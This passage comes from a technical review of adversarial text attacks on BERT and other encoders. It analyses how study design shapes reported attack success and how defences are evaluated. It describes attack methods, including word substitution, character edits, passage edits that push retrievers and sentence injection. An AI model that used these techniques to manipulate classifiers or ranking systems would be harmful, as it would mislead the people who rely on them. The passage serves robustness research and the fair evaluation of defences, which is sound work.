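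Text length matters more when a study limits the attack. A fixed cap on queries protects long texts, as in the TCAB collection. The effect of a cap on the share of words changed depends on where the classifier stops reading, which papers often don't report. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and developers often choose a lower limit to save time. Suppose a classifier reads only the first 100 words of a 200-word review and the attack may change 10% of the words. The attack can make all 20 changes in the half that the model reads, which doubles the effective cap to 20%. TextFooler's ranking would tend to put the changes there, because deleting a word far beyond the cut-off leaves the model's confidence unchanged.

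### Labels and tasks

Having more labels could make a model either harder or easier to attack. With two labels, the prediction flips as soon as the model's confidence in the correct one drops below 50%. With four, as in AG News, the model can still predict the correct label with just over 25% confidence if the other three share the rest evenly, so an attack may have to lower that confidence further. But an untargeted attack can succeed by getting the model to predict any of three wrong labels, rather than only one.

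Wang and Lin's *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) tested tasks with more options, but its results don't settle whether the number of options affects attack success. TextFooler made RoBERTa lose 92.4% of its correct answers on the two-label MR dataset. It succeeded on only 18.6% of commonsense questions with three possible answers and 19.4% of those with five. In the multiple-choice tasks, however, the model scores each answer separately and picks the highest-scoring one, and TextFooler made only 12 to 16 queries per question. TextFooler evidently had few words to change, which alone could explain the low rates.

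The type of task has a larger and clearer effect. Wang and Lin fine-tuned BERT-base on four two-label datasets and attacked each complete test set with TextAttack's default version of TextFooler. Accuracy fell to 3.9% on MR and 6.6% on SST-2. It fell to 2.3% on MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, but only to 44.5% on SciTail, an entailment dataset. TextFooler flipped 97% of the correct answers on MRPC and 52% on SciTail, although both datasets consist of sentence pairs.

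One possible reason is that replacing a word can easily break an entailment but seldom creates one. TextFooler would then succeed mainly on SciTail pairs labelled "entailment", much as it made models misclassify real news as fake more easily than the reverse. Results for each label would test this. The explanation can't cover every pair task, though, because an accuracy of 2.3% on MRPC means that the attack changed predictions in both directions between "paraphrase" and "not a paraphrase".

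The task can change which attack is stronger. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy was 28.1% under TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with word replacements, and far lower under TextFooler. On SciTail, its accuracy was 32.2% under TextBugger and 44.5% under TextFooler.

Attacks on entailment models can also differ in which sentence they may alter. In the SNLI examples that Jin and colleagues print, TextFooler changes only the hypothesis, the second and usually shorter sentence. SNLI hypotheses average eight words, so the attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 4.0% by replacing one or two words per pair. An attack that could also alter the premise would have many more words to choose from, and a paper might still describe it as "TextFooler on SNLI".

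### The choice and number of test texts

A dataset's name doesn't fully identify the texts a study used. MR has no official test set, so researchers make their own split. Jin et al. and Morris et al. used 90% of the sentences for training and 10% for testing, while Wang and Lin used 80% for training and set aside another 10% for choosing settings. Unless researchers share their split, each study attacks different sentences.

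SST-2 has at least two versions. Wang and Lin trained on 6,920 whole sentences, but another common version has 67,349 training phrases, many of them fragments of the same sentences. For AG News, Jin and colleagues joined each item's headline to its description. A study that used only the description would have shorter texts and might lose the most informative words.

Most studies then attack a random sample, which adds sampling error. If the model withstands the attack on a share a of n texts, the 95% interval is approximately

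a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

At an after-attack accuracy of 15%, the 95% confidence interval is ±2.2 percentage points for 1,000 texts and ±7.0 for 100, so a result from 100 texts is compatible with anything from 8% to 22%. When two studies each draw 1,000 texts separately, the interval for the difference between their results is about ±3.1 points. Testing both models on the same texts removes much of this uncertainty, because a researcher can then compare the results text by text.

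Wang and Lin recommend attacking the whole test set. On AG News, which has 7,600 test items, this would reduce the error to ±0.8 points but take about 2.7 million queries at TextFooler's average of 357 per item. On MR it makes almost no difference, since Wang and Lin's whole test set has only 1,066 sentences. A larger sample also can't correct for differences in the model or the attack's code.

### Repeat runs of the same test

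Several studies have tested BERT with nominally the same attack and dataset. The last column below gives the 95% sampling error, calculated from the number of correctly classified texts.

| Attack and dataset | Study | Success rate (%) | Sampling error (± points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, AG News | Jin and colleagues | 86.7 | 2.2 |
| TextFooler, AG News | Hauser and colleagues | 85.0 | 2.3 |
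| TextFooler, AG News | Li, Xu and colleagues | 79.6 | 2.6 (if 1,000 texts) |
| TextFooler, MR | Jin and colleagues | 86.6 | 2.3 |
| TextFooler, MR | Morris and colleagues | 91.1 | 1.9 |
| TextFooler, MR | Wang and Lin | 95.4 | 1.4 |
| PWWS, AG News | Hauser and colleagues | 65.0 | 3.0 |
| PWWS, AG News | Chiang and Lee | 57.3 | 1.1 |

The first two TextFooler results on AG News differ by less than two points, a gap that the random choice of texts could easily produce. This is reassuring because the two groups trained their own models two years apart, and one used the original program while the other used TextAttack. The third result is too low to be explained by sampling error alone, but Li, Xu and colleagues added their own limits to the attack, including the 30% cap on changed words.

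The MR results agree less well. Morris and colleagues also print 86.6% for this dataset, but that figure matches Jin and colleagues' published accuracies, so only their 91.1% is a fresh measurement. (Their main table seems to mix older results with new ones, since its 95.1% for MNLI differs from the 88.7% that Jin and colleagues' accuracies imply.)

That leaves three separate measurements on MR, at 87%, 91% and 95%, which differ by more than sampling error would normally produce. The attack's code probably accounts for some of the difference. Jin and colleagues' program averaged 166 queries per sentence, while Morris and colleagues' run in TextAttack averaged 77. But Wang and Lin also used TextAttack, and their result is four points higher than Morris and colleagues'. The remaining differences include the library version, the data split and the model's training.

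For PWWS, the gap is nearly eight points. Chiang and Lee analysed a stored collection of attacks on the full AG News test set and counted 4,140 successes. Dividing that count by the unrounded success rate, 0.5725, gives about 7,231 attempts, or 95.1% of the test set. The collection's creators therefore did not divide by all 7,600 texts, which would have included those the model already got wrong. The 95.1% also matches the clean accuracy that Singh and colleagues measured for TextAttack's ready-made BERT classifier, so the stored attacks probably targeted that model. Hauser and colleagues trained their own, which may well explain most of the gap, although a change in the library between the two runs could have contributed.

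### What "BERT" leaves open

BERT comes in a base version and a large version, which has 24 layers and about three times as many parameters. Each has a cased and an uncased form. Uncased BERT converts text to lower case and strips accents, so attacks that only change capitals or add accents cannot affect it, but they do change a cased model's input. Jin and colleagues, Hauser and colleagues, and Wang and Lin all used the base uncased version, so neither size nor case explains the differences between their results.

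Their training differed more. Hauser and colleagues trained for two passes over the data. Wang and Lin trained for four and tried three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the model's parameters. They chose the rate with the highest accuracy on unaltered validation texts. That is a sensible way to choose a classifier, but settings that give the same accuracy on unaltered texts may differ in accuracy under attack.

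Earlier fine-tuning can also affect a classifier's measured robustness. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) compares BERT fine-tuned on a single dataset with BERT fine-tuned on another dataset first. The A2T attack succeeded on 25% of texts when BERT had trained only on the final dataset, 19% when it had first trained on one other dataset, and 33% when it had first trained on a different one. TextFooler's success rate stayed between 64% and 67%, so a study that used only TextFooler would have concluded that the earlier training made no difference.

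*Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) compares published classifiers with models that developers had fine-tuned further from them. Across six attacks and four datasets, robustness fell in all eight pairs built on BERT's architecture, by 16.84% on average and by more than 30% in two of them. It rose in both pairs built on Electra, another encoder. Two pairs are too few to attribute the difference to architecture with much confidence, but the BERT results are a reason to record which model a downloaded model was fine-tuned from.

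### Random seeds

Two training runs with identical settings but different random seeds produce different models. The seed is a number that determines the random initial values of the classification head and the random order of the training examples.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times on MNLI, varying only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set. The researchers also tested the models on HANS, a dataset designed to detect reliance on shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On examples like this, where the subject and object are swapped, accuracy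 ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points.

McCoy and colleagues propose that training can end in many solutions that fit the training data equally well, and that small random differences determine which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the runs that generalise well and the runs that use the shortcut lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of parameter settings with low training error, separated by a barrier of higher error.

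HANS gives every model the same sentences and does not search for each model's weak points, so it is not an attack. Performance was also fairly stable across runs in five of its six main categories. The experiment shows that runs with similar clean accuracy can still differ greatly, but it does not measure how much after-attack accuracy varies.

Morris and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained five BERT models on the original MR data, five with TextFooler's adversarial texts added, and five with texts from their stricter attack added. They then attacked all 15 with 1,000 test sentences. The extra texts did not significantly change average robustness, but robustness varied considerably between random starts and between successive passes over the data in the same run.

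This casts doubt on an earlier result by Jin and colleagues, who added adversarial texts to the MR training data and found that accuracy under TextFooler rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. With 1,000 sentences, the sampling error of that difference is about ±3 points, so the choice of test sentences probably did not produce the gain, but the choice of training run could have. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model on each dataset and happened to see an improvement.

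Not every comparison is this unstable, as the close agreement between the first two AG News results shows. But those two models began from the same pretrained BERT, as did nearly all the others in these studies, so their agreement says nothing about what would happen if someone repeated the pretraining. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, did repeat it, 25 times, and fine-tuned each resulting model five times per task. On most tasks the original BERT's clean accuracy fell within the range of the new models, but on one it beat all 25 and on another it did worse. They did not attack the models. (The "robustness" in their subtitle refers to whether a finding holds across training runs.)

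"The MultiBERTs: BERT Reproductions for Robustness Analysis" introduces the Multi-Bootstrap, a way to calculate uncertainty that can be applied to adversarial testing. Suppose a researcher has attacked several models with the same test texts. The procedure draws a random set of the models, with repeats allowed, and separately draws a random set of the texts in the same way. It averages the results for those models and texts, then repeats the process many times. The spread of the averages reflects chance variation in both the models and the texts.

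A made-up example shows why both matter. Assume that after-attack accuracy is about 15% and varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the two sources of error are independent, the standard error in percentage points is roughly

√(5² / m + 1,275 / n)

for m models and n texts, where 1,275 is 15 × 85. One model and 1,000 texts give a 95% interval of about ±10 points, and the full AG News test set only narrows it to ±9.8. Five models and the original 1,000 texts give ±4.9. If seeds vary that much, a researcher with a limited number of queries learns far more by training additional models than by attacking additional texts.

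### BERT and other encoders

Wang and Lin used the same settings to attack BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa-v3 and BGE-M3, a newer model with about five times as many parameters as BERT-base. The table shows accuracy after TextFooler, with accuracy after TextBugger in brackets.

| Dataset | BERT (%) | RoBERTa (%) | DeBERTa-v3 (%) | BGE-M3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6.6 (28.1) | 7.8 (31.5) | 8.6 (39.7) | 6.6 (38.0) |
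| MR | 3.9 (22.8) | 6.8 (31.8) | 9.9 (34.2) | 5.2 (33.3) |
| MRPC | 2.3 (3.3) | 6.1 (9.6) | 3.0 (9.9) | 4.8 (12.2) |
| SciTail | 44.5 (32.2) | 42.8 (31.7) | 47.0 (33.8) | 45.0 (35.3) |

BERT scores lowest, or ties for lowest, in six of the eight comparisons, and DeBERTa scores highest in five. But under TextFooler the encoders differ by at most six points on any one dataset, while BERT's score differs by 42 points between MRPC and SciTail. Under TextBugger the encoders differ by more, up to about 12 points. The table gives one result for each combination, so seed variation could account for some of the smaller gaps.

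The ranking also depends on where an attack gets its replacement words. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) compares BERT and RoBERTa under two versions of the A2T attack. BERT tended to be more vulnerable than RoBERTa to the standard version, but less vulnerable to the version that takes replacement words from a masked language model's predictions. This held with and without adversarial training. Researchers who report that RoBERTa is more robust than BERT therefore need to specify the attack.

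Evidence on ModernBERT is thinner and harder to compare. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) tests it as a detector of AI-written text, after training on both original and altered examples. The main measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random AI-written text higher than a random human-written one, which was about 0.998 under simple character changes and 0.962 under synonym replacement. On a stricter measure, with the detector set to flag only 1% of human texts by mistake, it caught about 51% of AI-written texts after sentence-level paraphrasing. ModernBERT therefore performed well against small edits and poorly against paraphrases. But neither measure converts into an after-attack accuracy, and the detector had already trained on altered texts, so these results can't show whether an ordinary ModernBERT classifier would withstand TextFooler better than BERT does.

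In the most recent comparison of encoders, *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) fine-tuned five Arabic and multilingual encoders on the same collection of tweets, labelled positive or negative, and ran six attacks on each. Paraphrasing reduced performance by 76% on average. Inserting diacritics, the small marks that indicate vowels, reduced the accuracy of some models by 92%. The tweets used for fine-tuning contained no diacritics, which is probably part of the reason. A model trained on text with diacritics might have done much better, in which case the result reflects the training data as much as the encoder.

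### A test without evidence of fine-tuning

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report a much larger gap between encoders. Using PromptBench, a library for evaluating language models, they found that TextFooler succeeded in 93.75% of its attempts against BERT-base on SST-2. BERT-Attack never succeeded against RoBERTa, nor did TextFooler against Flan-T5, a model that generates text. They conclude that RoBERTa and Flan-T5 are remarkably resilient and that BERT is highly vulnerable.

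Gidatkar and colleagues' attack success rate against BERT is close to the 92.8% implied by Wang and Lin's results on SST-2, but Gidatkar and colleagues' BERT classified only 48 of 100 unaltered texts correctly, while Wang and Lin's scored 91.5%. Guessing would achieve about 50% with two labels. Gidatkar and colleagues describe no fine-tuning step, and they list their reliance on pretrained models as a limitation. The classification head most likely still had its random starting values. If so, the 45 successful attacks flipped answers that were correct by luck, and the result does not belong in a comparison of fine-tuned classifiers.

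RoBERTa's perfect score rests on seven failed attacks, so the 95% interval for the true attack success rate runs from 0% to 41%. Gidatkar and colleagues report testing RoBERTa on question answering, so the comparison with BERT changes the task as well as the model. RoBERTa's clean accuracy was 35% in one table and 20% in another, which suggests that it may have given the same answer to every input. That could also explain the perfect score, because such a classifier is right whenever that answer is correct and no attack can change its prediction.

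## How defended models are tested

Nearly all the victim models discussed so far were ordinary fine-tuned classifiers. Researchers have also proposed many ways to make BERT harder to fool, and they report after-attack accuracy for the defended models too. That accuracy also depends on how much the defender knew about the attack and on whether anyone ran the attack on the defended model.

### Training on altered inputs

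The most direct defence is adversarial data augmentation. The developer attacks the training texts, adds the successful results to the training set under their original labels, and trains the model again. This is slow. Hauser and colleagues report 45 hours for AG News, compared with 19 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. Even then, the added texts are a tiny sample of what an attack could try. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, fill some of the gaps by mixing pairs of training examples. Words have no average, so they average the vectors that BERT computes for two texts:

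x̂ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

They mix the labels in the same proportion. With λ = 0.7, mixing a positive review with a negative one gives a training example labeled 70% positive and 30% negative.

Other defences skip the attack and disturb the embeddings, the vectors that BERT receives for the words of a text. Li, Xu and colleagues write the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

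X stands for the text's embeddings, y for its correct label, θ for the model's parameters and L for the loss, which measures the model's error. The inner part searches for the disturbance δ, no larger than ε, that maximizes the loss. This ε is unrelated to the similarity threshold ε of the perturbation budget. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that worst-case loss, averaged over the training data.

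Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximization in a few steps. Each step moves δ a distance α in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then shrinks δ back to size ε if it has grown larger. FreeLB works similarly but updates the model with the gradients from every step, while PGD uses only the last.

Neither method needs a list of synonyms, but a replacement word's embedding may lie well outside the small region that training covered. DNE (Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble) and ASCC (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination) therefore train on weighted averages of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. Both need a synonym list, and an attacker may use a different one.

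### What a certificate guarantees

The evidence for all these defences is empirical, showing that certain attacks fail more often. A certified defence instead provides proofs for individual texts that no alteration of a specified kind can change the model's prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

Interval bound propagation proves robustness by tracking ranges of values through the network. Suppose one number in a word's embedding lies between 0.4 and 0.7 across all the word's permitted synonyms, and another lies between 0.1 and 0.3. If the next layer computes twice the first minus the second, the result lies between 0.5 and 1.3. Repeating this for every layer gives a range for each label's final score. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no combination of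 synonyms can flip the prediction. The ranges tend to widen at each layer because the calculation combines extremes that may never occur together. Hauser and colleagues note that these methods don't yet scale to large models and datasets.

SAFER and RanMASK treat the model as a black box. They classify many randomly altered copies of a text and take a majority vote. SAFER swaps words for synonyms, and RanMASK hides words.

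A made-up example shows how hiding words can give a guarantee. Take a news item of 44 words, and let each copy show only four of them. If an attacker changes two words, both are among the 40 hidden ones in

(40/44) × (39/43) ≈ 82.5%

of the copies, and those copies are the same as before the attack. The attacker can therefore influence at most 17.5% of the votes. If 75% of the copies voted for the correct label, at least 57% still do, and the prediction stands whatever the two new words are. With three changed words the guaranteed share falls to 49.6%, so the proof fails. (In practice the vote share is an estimate from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated high probability.)

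Certified accuracy and after-attack accuracy approach the truth from opposite sides. Let R again be the share of texts that the model classifies correctly and that no permitted alteration can break. Then, for one model and one set of permitted alterations,

certified accuracy ≤ R ≤ after-attack accuracy

If one model has a certified accuracy of 40% and another has an after-attack accuracy of 50%, either could be more robust. For example, the first might have an R of 60% and the second an R of 30%.

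The permitted alterations usually differ as well. SAFER's guarantee covers any number of replacements from its own synonym list, while RanMASK's allows any replacement words but limits how many can be changed. For comparison, TextFooler changes nine or ten words in an average AG News item. A guarantee against all possible words isn't always desirable. Changing "good" to "bad" can reverse the sentiment of a short review, and a classifier certified against every one-word change would have to keep the original label, which would now be wrong.

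### Eleven defences in one test

Li, Xu and colleagues applied eleven defences to BERT and ran TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack on each defended model, using 1,000 test texts per dataset and the limits described earlier. Defences that needed synonyms took them from GloVe embeddings, while the attackers' lists came from counter-fitted embeddings. For SAFER and RanMASK, Li, Xu and colleagues averaged the model's scores over the random copies (100 for AG News, 16 for IMDB) instead of taking a vote, because voting hides the scores that these attacks rely on. The certificates therefore don't cover the versions they tested.

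The table shows accuracy in percent. TA-VAT and InfoBERT are other variants of training on perturbed embeddings, and MixADA is the mixing method of Si and colleagues.

| Defence | AG News: clean | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: BERT-Attack | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Data augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
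| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 39.1 | 19.0 | 7.6 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
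| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++ is Li, Xu and colleagues' own method. It removes FreeLB's limit ε on the perturbation δ, so the only bound on the size of δ after t steps of length α is tα. On AG News, FreeLB++ leads by almost 13 points under TextFooler but comes seventh of the eleven under BERT-Attack, where RanMASK is first. Removing the limit raised FreeLB's accuracy from 31.6% to 51.5% against TextFooler but lowered it slightly, from 43.9% to 41.8%, against BERT-Attack. Whether FreeLB++ appears to be a large advance therefore depends on which attack a paper uses.

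The ranking of defenses also changes with the dataset. Under TextFooler, data augmentation is second on AG News but tied for last on IMDB, while SAFER moves from tied for fifth on AG News to second on IMDB. FreeLB++ ranks first on IMDB under both attacks, but its lead over SAFER under BERT-Attack is 1.4 points, a gap that the choice of test texts could easily produce.

Another experiment suggests that a defence's settings can matter as much as its design. PGD is the weakest defence on AG News under TextFooler, with 24.8% accuracy. When Li, Xu and colleagues removed its limit ε as well, accuracy rose to 45.2% under TextFooler and 45.3% under BERT-Attack. This simple method's lower score was slightly above the lower score of FreeLB++, their own method. They had searched for the best number of steps for FreeLB++ but based the other defences' settings on the original papers, so a search might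 have improved some of those defences too.

A defence's reputation can depend heavily on its original test, as MixADA shows. Si and colleagues tested it on IMDB against the TextFooler attack. RoBERTa's accuracy under attack rose from 12.5% with data augmentation alone to 51.8% with mixing. For BERT, the best mixing variant raised it from 3.1% to 17.4%. In the common test, mixing was no better than plain data augmentation on either dataset.

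### Giving the defence the attacker's word list

Papers on SAFER, DNE and ASCC tested these defences with the same synonym list for attacker and defender. Li, Xu and colleagues measured how much this affects the results by running each defence on AG News with and without a shared list.

| Defence | TextFooler: separate lists (%) | TextFooler: shared list (%) | TextBugger: separate lists (%) | TextBugger: shared list (%) |
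|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 46.6 | 41.2 | 55.4 |
| DNE | 28.7 | 44.9 | 28.2 | 42.2 |
| ASCC | 28.2 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 44.2 |

When defenders and attackers share a synonym list, the defences score 11 to 16 points higher under TextFooler. This would have put all three defences above everything in the main table except FreeLB++. The separate lists already overlapped considerably. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers', and for those words the attackers' list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. A less similar list might have lowered the defences' scores further.

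Li, Xu and colleagues recommend that future tests keep the attacker's word list from the defender, because no one can control which words a real attacker uses. The shared-list figure still measures how well the method works when the defender has guessed the attack correctly. Papers should report it alongside the figure obtained when the list is withheld, and a paper that gives only one should say which.

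### Whether adversarial texts help

As described earlier, Jin and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's output made BERT more robust on MR, while Morris and colleagues found no significant change. Results from other datasets make the disagreement easier to understand. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler before and after data augmentation. (The accuracies for Hauser and colleagues follow from their success rates.)

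| Study | Dataset | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | AG News | 14.2 | 41.3 |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | AG News | 19.1 | 38.6 |
| Si and colleagues (RoBERTa) | AG News | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | IMDB | 10.3 | 19.0 |
| Si and colleagues | IMDB | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Si and colleagues | SST-2 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Jin and colleagues | MR | 11.5 | 18.7 |
| Jin and colleagues | SNLI | 4.0 | 8.3 |
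| Hauser and colleagues | Yelp | 9.3 | 4.7 |

On AG News, three groups found gains of 19 to 27 points. On the sentiment datasets, the change ranges from a loss of about five points to a gain of about nine, small enough for differences between training runs to matter. Jin et al. and Morris et al. therefore disagree about a dataset where any real effect is probably modest, and neither result is strong evidence about news topics.

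Hauser and colleagues suggest that the stored texts failed on Yelp because its reviews are easy to attack. Many of the adversarial texts differ from the originals by only a word or two, so the model learns little from them. Making new adversarial texts throughout training takes more computation, but it did help on Yelp. TextFooler's success rate fell from 90.5% to 59.5%, even though Hauser and colleagues stopped the training early, after 108 hours.

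Replacing important words at random during training, which took nine hours, gave a still better result of 29.8%. This method draws its replacements from the same counter-fitted embeddings as the attack, with the same minimum similarity. That gives it an advantage, and the figure might be much worse against an attacker who used another source of words.

### Stored attacks and live attacks

Hauser and colleagues also report attack success rates below 5% after adding a step when the model is in use. The system makes eight copies of each incoming text and replaces 40% of the words in each copy, apart from function words, with random neighbours from the embeddings. It then adds up the model's scores over the copies and predicts the label with the highest total. On AG News, adding this step to the model trained with random replacements lowered TextFooler's success rate from 52.4% to 3.9%.

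But TextFooler never attacked the complete system. It attacked the model alone, and Hauser and colleagues then passed the successful texts through the extra step, which restored the correct label for 92.5% of them. The reported figure is the product of the two results:

52.4% × (1 − 0.925) ≈ 3.9%

Stored adversarial texts are probably easy to repair because TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips. Many of its texts will lie just across the boundary between two labels, where almost any disturbance can push them back. Hiding a random 5% of the tokens repaired 63% of the stored attacks on AG News. An attacker with access to the complete system would keep changing words until the combined prediction flipped.

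Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect the system to still be hard to attack. SAFER offers a partial check because it also averages scores over copies with random synonyms, and Li, Xu and colleagues attacked it as a whole. When SAFER used the same word list as the attacker, TextFooler succeeded on 50.3% of AG News texts. The two systems were trained differently and attacked under different limits, so this isn't an estimate for Hauser and colleagues' system, but it is a reason to doubt that the 3.9% figure would hold under a live attack.

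Si and colleagues show that an undefended model can appear robust when tested on stored adversarial texts. They attacked a BERT classifier for IMDB with TextFooler, which reduced its accuracy to 3.5%, and kept the altered reviews. They then fine-tuned BERT twice more, changing only the random seed. The new models scored 76.6% and 76.2% on the stored reviews, but 1.6% and 2.5% when TextFooler attacked them directly. Papers don't always make clear which kind of test they used, and Si and colleagues had to email some authors to find out.

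*FireBERT* (Mein, Hartman and Morris, 2020) tested its defences both ways on MNLI. One defence, FACT, trains the model on texts with randomly replaced words. Another, FIVE, leaves the model unchanged but, at prediction time, adds random noise to the embedding of an important word and averages the results.

| Model | Stored TextFooler texts (%) | Live TextFooler attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 2.9 | 12.7 |
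| BERT, fine-tuned again | 50.1 | not reported |
| FACT | 80.0 | 31.6 |
| FIVE | 63.2 | 46.3 |

Mein and colleagues caution that the two columns are not directly comparable, because the live attack used different texts and TextFooler's own way of calculating accuracy. Defences can still be compared within each column, where FACT does better on stored texts and FIVE does better under live attack. On IMDB, simply fine-tuning BERT again raised accuracy on the stored texts from 0.2% to 82.7%, and FACT added less than five points to that.

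### Adaptive attacks

A live attack can still be a poor test if the attacker ignores how the defence works. FIVE's noise is random, so TextFooler may get a different confidence score each time it submits the same text, which makes it harder to rank words and compare candidates. An attacker who knew about the noise could submit each text several times and average the scores.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who knows the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. The paper compares this final check to evaluating a model on its test data.

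Even researchers who test a defence with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for that defence, often fail to test it adequately. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, most of them for image classifiers. Nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented every defence, and in most cases reduced the model's accuracy to that of an undefended one. Their attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the full defence, including any preprocessing of the input, and conclude that no automatic procedure can replace adapting the attack to each defence.

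*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) recommends using a word-recognition model to correct typos before the text reaches BERT. Its tests restricted where the attacker could put typos, for example by protecting the first and last letters of each word. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) introduces Charmer, an attack that can insert, delete or replace a character anywhere. Without the earlier restrictions, Charmer succeeded on 100% of texts against BERT defended by spelling correctors.

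The earlier restrictions had made the attack much weaker even without a corrector. On an undefended BERT classifier for QNLI, a dataset of question and sentence pairs, the misspelling attack from the 2019 paper succeeded on 17.7% of texts, while Charmer succeeded on 97.7% with an average of about two character edits. The correctors' good results may have been accurate for the attack they faced, but part of the protection came from the restrictions on that attack. Because Charmer combines a stronger search with a wider threat model, this comparison doesn't show how the correctors would do against its search under the original restrictions.

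Li, Xu and colleagues used live attacks but not adaptive ones, because they ran the same three against every defence. An attack designed for FreeLB++ might therefore push the model's accuracy below 51.5%.

### Recent tests on text scoring models

More recent work tests whether training against one attack protects against others. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score texts instead of labeling them: retrievers and rerankers, which rank passages for a search query, and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers. The retriever is built on BERT-base. In the main tests, the attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first. These tests don't need to check whether the edited passage keeps its meaning, although enough edits could make it relevant to the query.

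For the three editing attacks, the table shows the average number of steps needed to fool the retriever, counting failures as 512, so higher is better. "Simple edits" are random changes to characters and words, HotFlip uses the model's gradients, and the third attack takes replacements from a gap-filling model. Sentence injection inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the passage's score rises, so a lower success rate is better.

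| Training | Simple edits (steps) | HotFlip (steps) | Gap-filling (steps) | Sentence injection (success, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.7 | 16.2 | 33.9 | 31.2 |
| On simple edits | 161 | 20.3 | 38.5 | 29.5 |
| PGD | 80.2 | 17.4 | 36.2 | 28.2 |
| On injected sentences and queries | 63.8 | 16.0 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| Combined | 163 | 24.2 | 44.0 | 10.4 |

Training on simple edits more than doubled the work needed for that attack but barely affected sentence injection. Training on injections did not protect against edits. Combining the methods, including training on HotFlip's edits, gave the broadest protection without reducing the retriever's average performance on ordinary searches.

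Tamber and colleagues also tested reward models by training chatbots with them. This training works as an adaptive attack because the chatbot learns whatever raises its score, including answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Chatbots trained with the defended reward models drifted less from their starting point, and a language-model judge preferred their answers, by 46% to 40% in one comparison.

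The editing attacks could try up to 256 candidate texts per step for 512 steps, or about 131,000 in all. With that budget, HotFlip and the gap-filling attack succeeded every time against every version of the retriever, so the number of steps they needed is a more useful measure than their success rate. Tamber and colleagues warn that smaller budgets make defences look stronger than they are. The same concern applies to the accuracies of defended BERT classifiers under TextFooler, which goes through the words of a text only once.

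## Confidence scores that hide weaknesses from the attack

Most of the attacks described so far choose each replacement by how far it lowers the victim model's confidence in the correct label. If that confidence barely changes, it doesn't distinguish useful replacements from useless ones. The attack may then fail on texts that the model could have been made to misclassify, and after-attack accuracy rises even though the model's predictions are no harder to change.

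### How temperature flattens the scores

A classifier first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits l₁, l₂ and so on into confidences that add up to 1:

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so the prediction stays the same. With two labels, the confidence in the correct one depends only on d, its logit minus the other label's:

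P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

In the made-up example below, an attacker has two candidate replacements, A and B, for one word of a film review and one candidate, C, for another word.

| Text | Gap d | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
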